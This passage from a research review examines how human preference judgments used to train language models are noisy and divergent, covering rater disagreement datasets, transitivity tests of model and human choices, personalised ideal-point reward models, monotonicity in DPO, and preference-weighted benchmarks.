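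The researchers tested their models only on pairs where the person had found one reply much better, because answers of "slightly better" were too unreliable. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the close calls, which, as with the kidney patients, are most informative about how people trade one quality against another.

People are also inconsistent when they judge how similar chatbot replies are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of replies, then rated some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the replies in the opposite order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Asking about a specific kind of similarity may have made the ratings more consistent, but a difference of two or three answers could be chance. Because both the date and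 the order changed, it is also unclear whether order affected anyone's answer.

### Length, layout and unclear requests

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of replies. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to preferences. Raters favoured different replies in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight or absent. The researchers then read samples of these pairs and noted the likely causes, often more than one per pair.

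| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear task | 20% | 22% |
| Factual or other errors | 14% | 24% |
| Taste in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One unclear prompt asked the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One reply introduced itself as a database, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both are sensible readings of the prompt. Clearer wording would probably have removed this disagreement, but it wouldn't make people agree about how long an answer should be. Raters as a group often favour longer replies, although Zhang and colleagues found that individuals frequently disagree about length.

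The researchers conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes. The table supports this only indirectly, because they inferred the causes from the replies and agreed only moderately on them (a kappa of about 0.6). They also had no repeated answers from the same rater, so they couldn't check whether someone who chose the longer reply would have chosen the shorter one a day later.

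*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from carelessness or vague instructions and keeping disagreement that comes from people's beliefs. But the two kinds can look alike because, as *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out, different groups may read the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

A standard reward model doesn't capture these differences. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the majority's choices in MultiPref. On new pairs where the raters agreed, it gave the reply it favoured an average 79% chance of being preferred, and it was similarly confident on pairs that divided them. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority's made the model less confident overall but did not solve the problem. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each reply scored 0.16 higher at detecting divisive pairs,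 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Raters can also agree with each other and still give too little weight to something important. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) estimates that refusing to answer lowered a reply's overall score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had much smaller weights. A reward model trained on such scores would learn those weights, even if people would not defend them. The paper also suggests that raters form a quick overall impression, which affects whether they notice particular errors. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which used mouse tracking to follow raters' reading, proposes asking comprehension questions about the end of each reply to make sure raters read both.

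### A test of one hidden score per option

A reward model gives each reply a single score. If people's choices really depend on the gap between two such scores, with similar noise for every option, they must pass a test called strong stochastic transitivity:

$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\} \quad\text{when } P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so it must be at least as large as either. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. Bradley–Terry predicts 90%, but the test doesn't depend on that formula. The three replies to college applicants fail the test because A beat B in 60% of comparisons and B always beat C, yet A beat C in only 60%.

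Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) applied the test to seven open-weight language models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. The models repeatedly compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, pedestrians in a self-driving car dilemma, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. In the car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

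Small violations can happen by chance, so the researchers simulated choices from a model with a single ordering and measured how much larger the real violations were. All seven language models had larger violations than the simulation, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. For the car dilemma, the average violation exceeded the simulated one by 2.6 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the language model.

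Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model mixes several consistent orderings, as a crowd does. Their mixture model often predicted new comparisons better than a single set of scores. But Gemma 4 31B failed the test on the car dilemma, and the mixture model found only one ordering in Gemma's choices, so something else must explain that failure. Different orderings also need not reflect different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third among the cities in some of its orderings and 41st in another, which reflects confusion about a fact.

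The researchers fitted the mixture model to human choices in the same dilemma from the online Moral Machine experiment. It assigned 59% of comparisons to an ordering that protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that protects doctors, executives and people obeying the law, and 15% to a third. These shares depend on assumptions about noise, because two equal groups with opposite preferences produce the same even splits as people answering at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues' proof about two-way choices implies.

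Applying the transitivity test to pooled human answers would reveal little about individuals, because a group can fail the test even when each member has a consistent ranking. Testing one person requires many answers from them about each of three pairs. MultiPref has only two replies to each prompt, which make just one pair. Even with enough data, a failure could have several explanations. In Xing's example, a person has a single ranking but notices some differences more easily than others, and their choice rates of 60%, 60% and 88% also fail the test.

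### Different ideal points in a shared space

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, use Coombs's ideal-point model to let raters want different things. A small neural network places replies in a shared space. Estimating everyone's ideal point separately would take too many answers, so PAL treats it as a weighted average of a few prototypes that all raters share:

$$u_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\, p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \quad \sum_k w_{ik} = 1.$$

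If there are two prototypes, one for brief replies and one for thorough ones, a single number describes each rater. For example, a 30% weight on brief replies leaves 70% for thorough ones. The algorithm learns the space, the prototypes and every rater's weights together. For a new rater, it keeps the space and prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights, which requires far fewer comparisons.

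| Data | One set of preferences for everyone | PAL |
|---|---|---|
| Images with colour filters added to create two groups | 75.4% | 95.2% |
| Real comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts | 59.3% | 59.7% |

The figures are the share of new comparisons predicted correctly, and the last is for PAL with five prototypes. The first result shows that PAL can find groups when they exist, but the researchers had created those groups themselves. On the real comparisons, PAL improved accuracy very little.

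Chen and colleagues blame the way such data are collected. The researchers who collected the summary comparisons kept only labellers who agreed with them well enough, and gave strict instructions about what to value. In a large set of image comparisons, users agreed on 94% of the 12,487 pairs that more than one of them had judged. This explanation is reasonable, but the raters may also have judged inconsistently, which no personal ideal point can predict. Another method, which adapted a much larger language model to individual raters, reached 61.7% on the summaries, so some of the remaining errors were predictable.

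In later audits, Zhang and colleagues found the kind of disagreement in MultiPref that PAL would need. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether raters have stable preferences before personalising a model. Without that check, PAL could fit an ideal point to someone's passing impressions.

### When a preferred reply loses points

In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) trained six Llama models with DPO and found that a preferred reply's score could fall, contrary to what the person who chose it would expect. The rejected reply's score could also rise.

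*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen with just two features. Suppose the features are the number of warnings and the number of examples in a reply, with invented starting weights of 1.0 and 0.8. A rater prefers a reply with one warning to a reply with two, so training lowers the weight of a warning to 0.5.

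| Reply | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred: one warning | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Rejected: two warnings | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Not compared: one example | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The preferred reply was 1.0 behind the rejected one and is now 0.5 behind, so the gap has shrunk, as it should. But the preferred reply has also fallen behind the third reply, which the rater never saw.

Comparisons show only differences between scores, so the fall in the score is not itself a fault. Ranking the third reply higher may be right if the rater dislikes warnings. But if the rater chose the first reply for a reason the features don't capture, the model has inferred the wrong preference and applied it to other replies. Fageot and colleagues also worry that people who notice such effects will misreport their preferences.

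Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a new comparison shifts the gap between the two replies' scores in favor of the preferred reply. The model must be at a minimum of its training penalty, and the new comparison must have a very small weight. They think it highly unlikely that language models can offer the same guarantee for the preferred reply's own score. Simpler models can, as in one of Fageot and colleagues' examples, where a video's score combines a score for its channel with a score of its own, and preferring the video never lowers its total.

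### Weights for benchmark questions

Preferences between whole systems can also show which test questions matter, much as a doctor's comparisons of classifiers showed how much each kind of error mattered. Benchmarks usually count every question equally. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) gave each of 21,065 questions its own weight and scored a model by the weighted sum of its results. They used the Bradley–Terry penalty to fit the weights to preferences between models.

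The hardest test used weights learned from smaller models to predict which of two models with at least 70 billion parameters would be preferred for helpfulness.

| Source of the preferences | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model ArmoRM | 54% | 68% | 78% |
| Reward model based on GPT-2 | 48% | 62% | 62% |

Learned weights helped a lot in the first case but did no better than the best single task in the second. The researchers conclude that the method works only if the benchmark is already somewhat related to the preferences.

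In both cases, the preferences came from reward models that scored the systems' answers to a separate benchmark. The experiment therefore shows that benchmark weights can reproduce a reward model's ranking, including for larger systems, but not that they match what users want. For honesty, the reward models were trained on GPT-4's judgments rather than people's, so the evidence about users is even less direct.

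Even if the weights predict preferences well, each one is hard to interpret. Gutierrez and colleagues describe each weight as its question's relevance to the preference. But they had only 4,364 models for 21,065 weights, so the weights could be very different without changing any of those models' scores.

The method normally needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. Choosing the most informative questions reduced the number of questions to 1,500 with little loss of accuracy. Some groups of as few as 20 models could also be enough, but the researchers identified them by trying many groups and checking the results, and they found no way to pick one beforehand.

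### What one answer per rater cannot separate

A dataset may record only that a rater chose a long reply over a short one. The rater may always like detail, or may have wanted it that day. They may have had no preference and picked the reply on the left. They may also have taken "helpful" to mean "thorough", when the developer meant "quick to use". All of these explanations fit the same record, and collecting one answer each from more raters doesn't separate them.

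Repeating the question after a delay would help, as it did in the kidney studies. Swapping the replies would reveal a habit of choosing the left one, and rewording the prompt would show whether the answer depends on surface details. Researchers need to make these changes one at a time and record who gave each answer. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that even a small set of repeated questions would be informative, so developers do not need to repeat the whole dataset.

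Repeating a question would not reveal a difference in how raters interpret it. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "thorough" will give the same answer every time. To discover that interpretation, someone has to ask the rater what they thought the question meant.
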